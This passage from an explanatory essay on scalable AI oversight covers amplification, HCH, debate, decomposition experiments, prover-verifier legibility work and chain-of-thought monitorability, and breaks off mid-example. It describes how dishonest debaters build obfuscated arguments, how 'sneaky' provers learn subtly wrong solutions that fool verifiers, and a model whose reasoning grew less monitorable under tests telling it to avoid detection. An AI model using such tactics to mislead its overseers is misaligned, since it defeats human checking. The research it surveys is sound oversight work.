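For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The model trained with amplification learned to solve all five puzzles without seeing any correct answers except the simple facts it could look up. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers.

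The model eventually answered in one step questions that the algorithm could only split into sub-questions. Its accuracy fell slightly with depth. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it copied. That system needed several correct sub-answers at once, so at each new depth it was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down.

The method needs far fewer examples, but this result comes from problems that split perfectly and an algorithm that never splits one badly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiment does not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. It does show that training can remain stable when a model starts out answering at random and learns from its own answers, a process that could easily have failed.

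### The same loop as AlphaGo Zero, without the wins

Amplification closely resembles expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero. The person and her assistants take the place of AlphaGo Zero's search, and the model learns to copy them, just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy the search.

The decomposition for one of the five puzzles includes a small search. To find the first step on the shortest path between two points, it gets a suggestion from the model, compares it with another suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the goal.

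The two loops differ in what corrects them. If AlphaGo Zero's search favours a losing plan, it loses games and learns to value that plan less. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions whose answers nobody can score, so it has no such result to learn from. Its only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the puzzles, the whole system stayed accurate because the facts it looked up were always right. The transport planner can look up ticket sales, but not how much a quieter street is worth. If she overrates it, the model learns to overrate it too, and no later round reveals the error.

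Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar point in 2018 in a long critique of Christiano's approach. He imagined a Go network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it thinks. A developer could train a second network to produce immediately the moves that the first reaches after longer thought, then repeat the process. But without training on wins and losses, the process can only reach the moves the network's own thinking leads to, which may be well short of good play.

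Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each works only briefly. On his view, the ceiling is what people would conclude after vastly more thought than anyone has ever given a question.

### Can a day's understanding add up to a deep idea?

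Yudkowsky's main doubt is whether small pieces of thinking can produce deep understanding. He imagines workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but who each exist for only one day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. None of them has time to learn calculus, and he knows of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it.

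Yudkowsky sees one way the workers could succeed. They could carry out, step by step, a program that none of them understands, much as the people in Hubinger's proof do. But then their good intentions wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the program was doing good or harm. He compares them to the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read. The man couldn't use the system to order a meal he likes.

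Christiano replied that he doesn't rely on a system being well-meaning just because its parts are. He thinks systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimization, and he wants to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without introducing those kinds. He accepted that well-meaning people could still end up running a dangerous optimizer together, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

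Guesses about the answer differ widely. In an online discussion of HCH, someone asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person. Such a tree would have about 1.1 billion people, working for over four million working years in total. Someone replied that the tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on long texts, but admitted that most people were less hopeful. The questioner pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

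This is close to Byrnes's argument that notes are no substitute for learning. A tree can write an excellent calculus textbook, but each new reader has only one day to study it. Distillation partly solves this, because after enough rounds the assistants are no longer beginners, and someone who needs a derivative can just ask for it. Today's language models start further ahead because they have already trained on the textbooks. That covers ideas people already have, but a tree that needs a new idea as deep as calculus would still have to build it from pieces that make sense to someone who doesn't yet have it.

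Hubinger expresses the same uncertainty. He says amplification won't match other kinds of AI if hard problems require flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, but it should if a person can always break a task she can't do into easier ones. He adds that only the trained people who supply the data need to be able to do this.

### Do hard problems come apart?

In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against HCH by comparing it to an infinite bureaucracy. He says most bureaucrats honestly try to help, but bureaucracies still do badly because coordinating people and dividing work cleanly are both hard.

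Wentworth's smallest example involves two people, a business owner who doesn't know the law and her lawyer, who doesn't quite know what she wants from a contract. He expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who knew the law herself. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thinks they still have no general solution. He also cited Ought's poor results with people who worked on programming problems in short relays.

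An engineer who replied to him said from experience that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they explain things to each other until they all understand most of it. The best solution to a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser won't see that. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

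Other researchers objected that HCH differs from a real office. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, noted that economists usually trace such inefficiencies to conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Others added that the copies need to work out a good way of cooperating only once, since every copy can then use it. Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2018 that the copies needn't work in parallel and that splitting the work only has to help a little.

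Wentworth was not convinced. He had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. In his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He described how a tree could fail even if everyone in it meant well. Somebody near the bottom abandons her question and sends up an urgent message that seems too important to leave out. The most gripping messages travel furthest, whether or not they are true. If only one leaf in 10,000 did this, there would still be about six such messages in the tree of 59,049 leaves.

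Many of Wentworth's examples show that splitting work is inefficient, but amplification can tolerate that because computers can repeat small steps far more times than any office could. The engineer's example is harder to answer. If the solution depends on seeing the laser and the algorithm together, one person has to hold both in her head, and adding more copies of her doesn't give any of them more time to do it. Wentworth's other strong point is that using decomposition to make AI safe requires almost everything to decompose, since a tree that handles nine parts of a problem well may still get stuck on the tenth.

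### When the overseer outgrows the copy

Even if people can split every problem, the model has to learn from an overseer who keeps getting stronger. Christiano came to see this as a big problem for pure imitation. The overseer can use several copies of the model, so she may give answers that the model can't produce by itself. Its closest approximation to those answers may be poor, as with the block-stacking robot that could match its trainer only by dropping the blocks.

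Suppose the overseer multiplies large numbers with her assistants' help and always gives an exact twelve-digit answer, but the model can work out only the first two digits. If it guesses the last ten, its logarithmic loss is 10 ln 10, or about 23. If it instead gives an honest rounded answer half the time, the loss rises by about 0.7 because the overseer never rounds, so training teaches the model to make up the last ten digits.

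The overseer could work at a lower level, as a teacher does with a child, and make her answers harder only when the model keeps up. Or the model could be trained to give answers she would rate highly, instead of copying hers. Hubinger calls the copying version imitative amplification and the rating version approval-based amplification. In the approval-based version, she can rate the rounded answer above the made-up one, and the model is free to find good answers in its own way. The two versions are the same if she rates each answer only by how close it is to her own, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* uses this to extend its result to approval-based amplification.

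Christiano and Ought both moved towards the approval-based version, Ought partly because experiments with people then need smaller trees. But the model now searches for answers the overseer will rate highly, so it can find ones she overrates, like the fourth move in the earlier example. With each round, her assistants help her catch more of these answers, but the model also gets better at finding them.

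Christiano has suggested using a KL penalty to keep the model close to an attempted imitation. A critic preferred to leave any searching to the overseer, who knows the situation and can decide how many options are safe to consider, whereas a training algorithm searches the same way everywhere. Christiano thinks the weak spots in the overseer's judgment need fixing in any case. He argues that an AI will have to search many possible actions for the highest-rated one, even after training, to compete with other systems.

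## Tests of decomposition with people and language models

Christiano hoped that experiments would show how far people can divide up their thinking. Ought ran some of the first such experiments in 2018, with people standing in for AI systems. Each participant saw a small piece of a problem, worked on it briefly and passed it on. Ought calls this approach factored cognition. A group working this way could outperform one person by doing more work with fewer mistakes, or by reaching an idea that none of its members would have had alone. Almost all the evidence so far is about the first kind.

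### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

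That averages 72 minutes per problem, about what one person would have needed, so many of the relays may have stopped too early. Only 25 of the 40 had more than five players. Ought (2018) also notes that some participants couldn't have solved these problems alone, which makes it hard to blame the failures on decomposition. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than on their own. These results, which Wentworth cited against HCH, are weak evidence.

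The longest relay went through 41 players and nearly seven hours of work without fixing a bug in one line of code. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and a large program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that. One participant recalls spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. This participant made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

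### Reading tests and film reviews

In Ought's other program, Mosaic, people split questions into trees, as in HCH. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations met for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

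The participants chose how to split the questions, and Ought expected them to become reliable with more practice and time. Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". But even complete success would only have matched what one person does in a few minutes. Ought also came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that a limit on how much text each person could read and write, for example 400 characters, would be better.

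Procedures that people already know are much easier to divide. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program that records how a person handles small questions and reuses the steps. Elkins already knew how to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and he worked through two short ones. The program could then evaluate any other expression without his help.

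In a later experiment, Ought (2020) used decomposition to check arguments rather than solve problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through subclaims, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

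| What the judges had to go on | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, with quotations | 69% |

Judges who saw some evidence did better than judges who saw none, but that is a low standard. The experts who had read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so the judges couldn't outperform them. Splitting the claims further may not have helped, since the last two rows differ by only about two claims out of roughly 50. Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and some other pass marks lowered the accuracy with subclaims to 59% or 55%.

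Some of the failures show what is lost when nobody reads the whole text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was spread across a review that might be 5,000 characters long, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters. In another review, a paragraph made a film sound good although no single sentence praised it.

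This is a small-scale version of the engineer's objection about the laser and the algorithm, because somebody has to see several things together. Ought hoped larger trees would help. A larger tree could include more of the review, but it would still have to convey a paragraph's overall effect in pieces.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to use a large tree without working through all of it. Two AI systems defend different answers, and each tries to narrow the disagreement down to a small claim that a person can judge, so the person follows only one path through the tree. This works only if an honest debater knows which path leads to the opponent's mistake.

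Researchers tried debate with people, using short but tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. According to *Writeup*, a report on the project, the aim was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

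One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could use that ability to find the factors.

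Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and they describe a general recipe for making such arguments. The debater gives several reasonable-sounding claims that support the answer. Each claim is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and there are ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows which one it is.

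Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve this, because honest arguments can look the same as obfuscated ones. Two honest physics arguments already had 20 to 30 steps, with much of the tree still to be written out. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument probably contains a mistake somewhere. Checking a step will rarely show the judge whether this is true, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one.

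Barnes and Christiano think this may limit amplification as well as debate. If training rewards answers that an overseer finds convincing, it can favour an answer with a long, plausible justification that nobody can fault, even if no one in the amplification tree intends to mislead.

They also point out that experts can often be rightly confident of an answer without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and trust them because they have worked before. Justifying everything in simpler terms makes the argument much longer and no longer matches how the expert thinks, so the expert may be unable to find a mistake in it. This is similar to Byrnes's worry about an overseer who has never learned linear algebra, except that here the expert can lose track of the argument too.

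### Rewarding arguments that can survive a mistake

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if checking random parts of it would probably reveal an error if its conclusion were wrong. This is possible if the argument is small enough, or if it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong. Later theoretical work turned the second condition into rules for debate.

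*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't reliably show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and on average she loses. Bob needs computing power comparable to hers, but he doesn't have to find the error.

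These rules also reject correct arguments whose conclusions depend on small changes in Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish these arguments from obfuscated ones. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of a stable argument.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method, with a guarantee for each claim rather than on average. In a version of their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and she says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support it.

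If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

They measure this sensitivity with a number ρ (rho). If Bob samples the subclaims in the right proportions, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. In the first case ρ is about 4, and in the second it is 50. If the debate goes down d levels before a person judges the final claim, Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least

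1/ρ^d

If ρ is 4 and the tree has five levels, this chance is 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. With 99 subclaims at every split, the whole tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. When every step of an argument has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps, and sampling doesn't reduce the work. This is true of mathematical proofs, although a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Where no such check is possible, people would need to find ways of splitting a problem so that a few mistakes don't change the answer. Neither paper shows how often hard problems can be split this way, and both results are mathematical, not tests with people or trained models.

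### Long books and scientific papers

Language models made larger tests possible because they can do many small steps cheaply. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books too long for the model to read at once. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People could write and compare summaries of one piece without reading the rest.

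The designers had chosen to split the books mostly by length. Decomposition let the model summarize much longer texts, but the results matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of the books. Many of the summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. A model given one passage can record what happens in it, but the passage may not show that a small detail becomes important 200 pages later.

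Ought returned to decomposition, this time with language models, in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert and colleagues, 2023). A developer writes a program that divides a question among several model calls. The developer then looks for the call that goes wrong and improves it by splitting it further or giving it more context. Reppert and colleagues compared the improved programs with ones that divided the work less.

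| Task | Less divided program | After iterated decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but they are measured against a weaker program rather than a skilled reader, and about a third of the final answers were still wrong. People also did much of the work of finding good decompositions. Ought hoped that systems would eventually do this work, because deciding how to split a task is itself a task they can work on.

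### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme example of decomposition involves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

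Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that completed more than a million steps without an error. Each model call receives only the information it needs for one move, and returns the move and the information the next call needs. MAKER keeps sampling answers to the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

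If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For calls that are wrong 1% of the time, this gives the following results over 1,048,575 moves:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
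| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average. Voting on complete solutions would fail, because almost every solution would contain an error. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, since a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. Voting makes things worse at any step where most calls make the same mistake, as it does when most chess players share a blunder. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes this voting as "stochastic redundancy", which repeats the question but doesn't check the answer by another method.

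MAKER did far better than a single model working through all the moves. It wasn't compared with a skilled person, who would need 12 days at one move per second and would probably make a mistake. But a person could write a short program that solves the puzzle perfectly. People already know optimal methods for it, and Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has defined the steps in advance, leaving open how a system could find a good decomposition by itself. Their result is therefore strong evidence that tiny steps can make a long task reliable, but it provides almost no evidence about insight.

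### Letting the model do the splitting

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to split up the work for each question. The designers give the model a long text as data in a programming environment, instead of having it read the text directly. The model can write code to search the text, cut it into pieces, and send pieces to other model calls with questions about them. It then combines the answers.

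The system handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the underlying model could read at once. It also helped with some texts that did fit. In one test, the model had to find all the pairs of entries in a long list that met certain conditions. GPT-5 scored under 1% on its own and nearly 60% with the recursive system. On short inputs, the model did slightly better on its own. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with other ways of using language models, not with skilled people. A person with enough time could find the same pairs, as could an ordinary database once someone had labelled the entries. Choosing a sensible way to search a text goes beyond following a fixed plan, but the system still mainly increases how much material the model can handle.

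In mathematics, good ways of splitting a problem are harder to find. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that has a simple mode and, for harder problems, a decomposition mode meant to prevent unstable proof plans. In the decomposition mode, a model called the decomposer first sets out the intermediate claims and their dependencies. If a proof fails, another model decides whether to retry the plan, revise it or replace it.

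QED separates planning from proving, but one model writes the whole proof and can see the plan, which avoids the problem the relay players had when they opened somebody else's notes. The system can make 18 proof attempts, with three plans, two revisions of each plan and three attempts per revision. A fair comparison would give the simple mode the same amount of computation, since extra attempts can raise the success rate without any decomposition.

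*Maestro* (2026) describes a system that does give separate parts of a proof to different workers. Before they start, a model acting as a "plan judge" checks whether the proposed lemmas, or intermediate results, divide the difficulty. The judge is told to reject a plan that leaves one lemma as hard as the original theorem or hides the main argument in the step that combines the lemmas, since such a plan can still look well organized. It is also told to look for a believable reason why the lemmas lead to the result. The workers prove the lemmas in Lean, so a computer can find the kind of faulty step that the physics debaters might have missed.

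This leaves much of the insight to whoever makes the plan. If a proof depends on thinking of the right lemma, a single planner has to think of it before the workers have anything useful to divide. To show that decomposition can supply insight as well as reliability, a system would have to find such a lemma through small steps, on a problem where skilled mathematicians and an undivided model with the same computing budget had both failed.

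## Whether people can still recognize the steps

The usual reply to the case for open-ended search is that people can recognize a good step even if they would never have found it. "Recognize" can mean that a person already uses the step, that she can follow it once someone shows it to her, or that only a machine can check it and she has to trust the result. She may also see that a step is sound without seeing its purpose, but an overseer who approves steps in advance has to see both.

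### Three kinds of step in one proof

All these kinds of step occur in the proof of the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. (Every country is in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.)

Mathematicians routinely use steps like the ones in this argument about colouring maps. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and consider one with the fewest countries possible. Four colours are then enough for any smaller map. Counting borders shows that countries have fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one country has five or fewer. If that country has three neighbours, we can merge it with one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it.

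Now suppose the country has four neighbours, coloured red in the north, blue in the east, green in the south and yellow in the west. The northern neighbour and all the red and green countries connected to it through other red and green countries form a chain. If this chain doesn't reach the southern neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the northern neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the southern neighbour, it separates east from west, so the chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the eastern neighbour can't reach the western one. Swapping blue and yellow along that chain frees blue. Few people would think of this, but most could follow it with a pencil and paper.

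The case with five neighbours is much harder. Alfred Kempe, who invented the swap, published a proof in 1879 that sometimes made two swaps at once. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere with each other. So people can follow a step and still misjudge whether it is valid.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken solved the four-colour problem with a long list of clusters of countries. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these clusters, and a computer confirmed that it can't contain any. A shorter proof from 1997 uses 633 clusters, some of them surrounded by a ring of 14 countries. There are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, even ignoring which colour is which, and the computer has to account for all of them. Much of this work consists of Kempe's swaps, but nobody could check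 it all by hand.

A reader can understand the swap and work through one of the smaller clusters without knowing why these 633 are enough. An overseer rating the steps in 1970 would have had the same problem. She could have judged whether a particular cluster belonged on the list, and so approved each step as sound, but she couldn't have judged whether anyone would ever complete the list. MONA requires the overseer to forecast how much each step will help, and her forecasts would have been largely guesswork.

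### What readable solutions cost

Rewarding a model only for right answers does not encourage solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reward on grade-school word problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The trained model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each question in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

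Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Accuracy dropped most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to be able to check the solutions.

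To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, provided they are correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The next verifier also trains on these solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

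The sneaky solutions became much harder to spot. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a seller has left, rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one is about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only mistake is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates need four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

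| Training | Gain in accuracy | How well people could check the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Well |
| Reward for correct answers only | Full gain | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Prover and verifier | About half the full gain | About as well as the starting model's |

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for readability a "legibility tax". The tax may be larger or smaller on other tasks, because the problems in this experiment were easy and all had known answers. The experiment also had a time limit, so it measured how quickly people can check a solution. With ten minutes, they might have understood many of the solutions that confused them.

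The verifier's size mattered too. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. But if a verifier really can be too weak for this method, people may eventually be too weak for it as models improve.

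They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. It learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and eventually fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. This is the same problem as the overrated fourth move. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but when people were tested, they showed no clear improvement in judging the solutions.

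Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the tax may be higher than necessary because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose separating the two. Developers first train a solver to be correct, then train a "translator" model to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. This suits problems where only the answer matters. It is less useful to an overseer who wants to know why a model chose a particular plan, because a clear write-up doesn't necessarily reveal how the solver reached its answer.

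### Readable reasoning in larger models

The best-known case of hard-to-read reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for right answers and a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response. Its base model had learned from text in several languages, and the reward did not depend on which language the reasoning used.

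When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A solution with 150 words out of 1,000 in the wrong language therefore earns a reward of 0.85. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the model to one language, with about the same performance in mathematics and slightly worse performance in programming.

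This made the reasoning more readable with little loss, but the formula only counts words. A model can earn the full reward for reasoning written entirely in English that nobody can follow, so the result doesn't show how much would be lost by keeping every step understandable.

Reasoning that people can read may also contribute little to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer or can be used to verify it. An overseer may therefore approve steps that the answer didn't depend on. The paper recommends training objectives and tests that target these two properties directly.

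OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the change "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

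OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The overview doesn't explain the decrease, so the finding isn't direct evidence about outcome training.

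Astra's record in mathematics shows that a model's finished work can be easy to verify even if its reasoning along the way is becoming harder to read. A computer could check its Erdős proofs line by line.

Reasoning could become even harder to read if models did more of it without writing anything down. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

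### Teaching grandmasters what a program knows

People can come to recognize more steps by learning from machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's network for patterns associated with particular plans, which they call concepts. They kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that they could teach to another AI system with no prior knowledge of them. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

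All four players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of its play, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier attempts, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show that the players would win more games.

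In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row so that it can regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Any beginner knows how to move a queen, and strong players regroup their pieces all the time, but doing so in this position is unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They suspect that people learn from experience which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero isn't bound by those habits.

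The study supports the view that people can learn to follow steps they would not have found. But it excluded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. The students were also among the best chess players in the world, and a less expert overseer might have learned much less.

### Go players after AlphaGo

There is much more data on Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,857,513 decisions that professional players made in the first 60 moves of games from 1950 to 2021. For each decision, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's preferred move. If the program's move gave a 52% chance and the player's gave 49%, the decision scored 100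 − 3 = 97.

Decision quality barely improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move in each game, the first to produce a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. The table shows the difference in decision quality, in percentage points, from ordinary moves made before superhuman programs appeared, after adjusting for differences between players and stages of the game.

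| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be noticeably worse than other moves, but are now almost as good. The improvements look small because they are averages per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points. Opponents improved as well, so nobody's chance of winning rose by that much.

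Players seem to have learned something about how to choose moves, because memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. The improvement also appeared in the roughly 60% of decisions that differed from KataGo's choice. It appeared in moves 21 to 50 as well, where there was little to memorize because 99% of games had already become unique by move 21. Players also got better at responding to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move.

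Shin and colleagues can't establish cause and effect, because every professional went through the same change at once. Still, such a sharp improvement after decades of little change is hard to explain without the programs.

These results show that the limit on approval can move. An overseer in 2021 could probably have recognized good openings that an equally talented overseer in 2015 would have rejected. But Go players learned from programs that had already found the moves by searching over outcomes and had shown their strength by winning. If approval had been the only reward from the start, there might have been no such program to learn from. The Go data show that people can catch up with discoveries made by outcome search, but not that they could have guided a program to them.

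### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, developers can let a model search freely for a proof and reward it when a proof checker such as Lean accepts the whole proof. The reward depends on the outcome, but every step must be valid. The checker doesn't test whether a step resembles human work, so it can accept steps that no mathematician would think of and reject familiar-looking ones that don't follow.

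A small example shows what such a check leaves out. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy

x² − 61y² = 1

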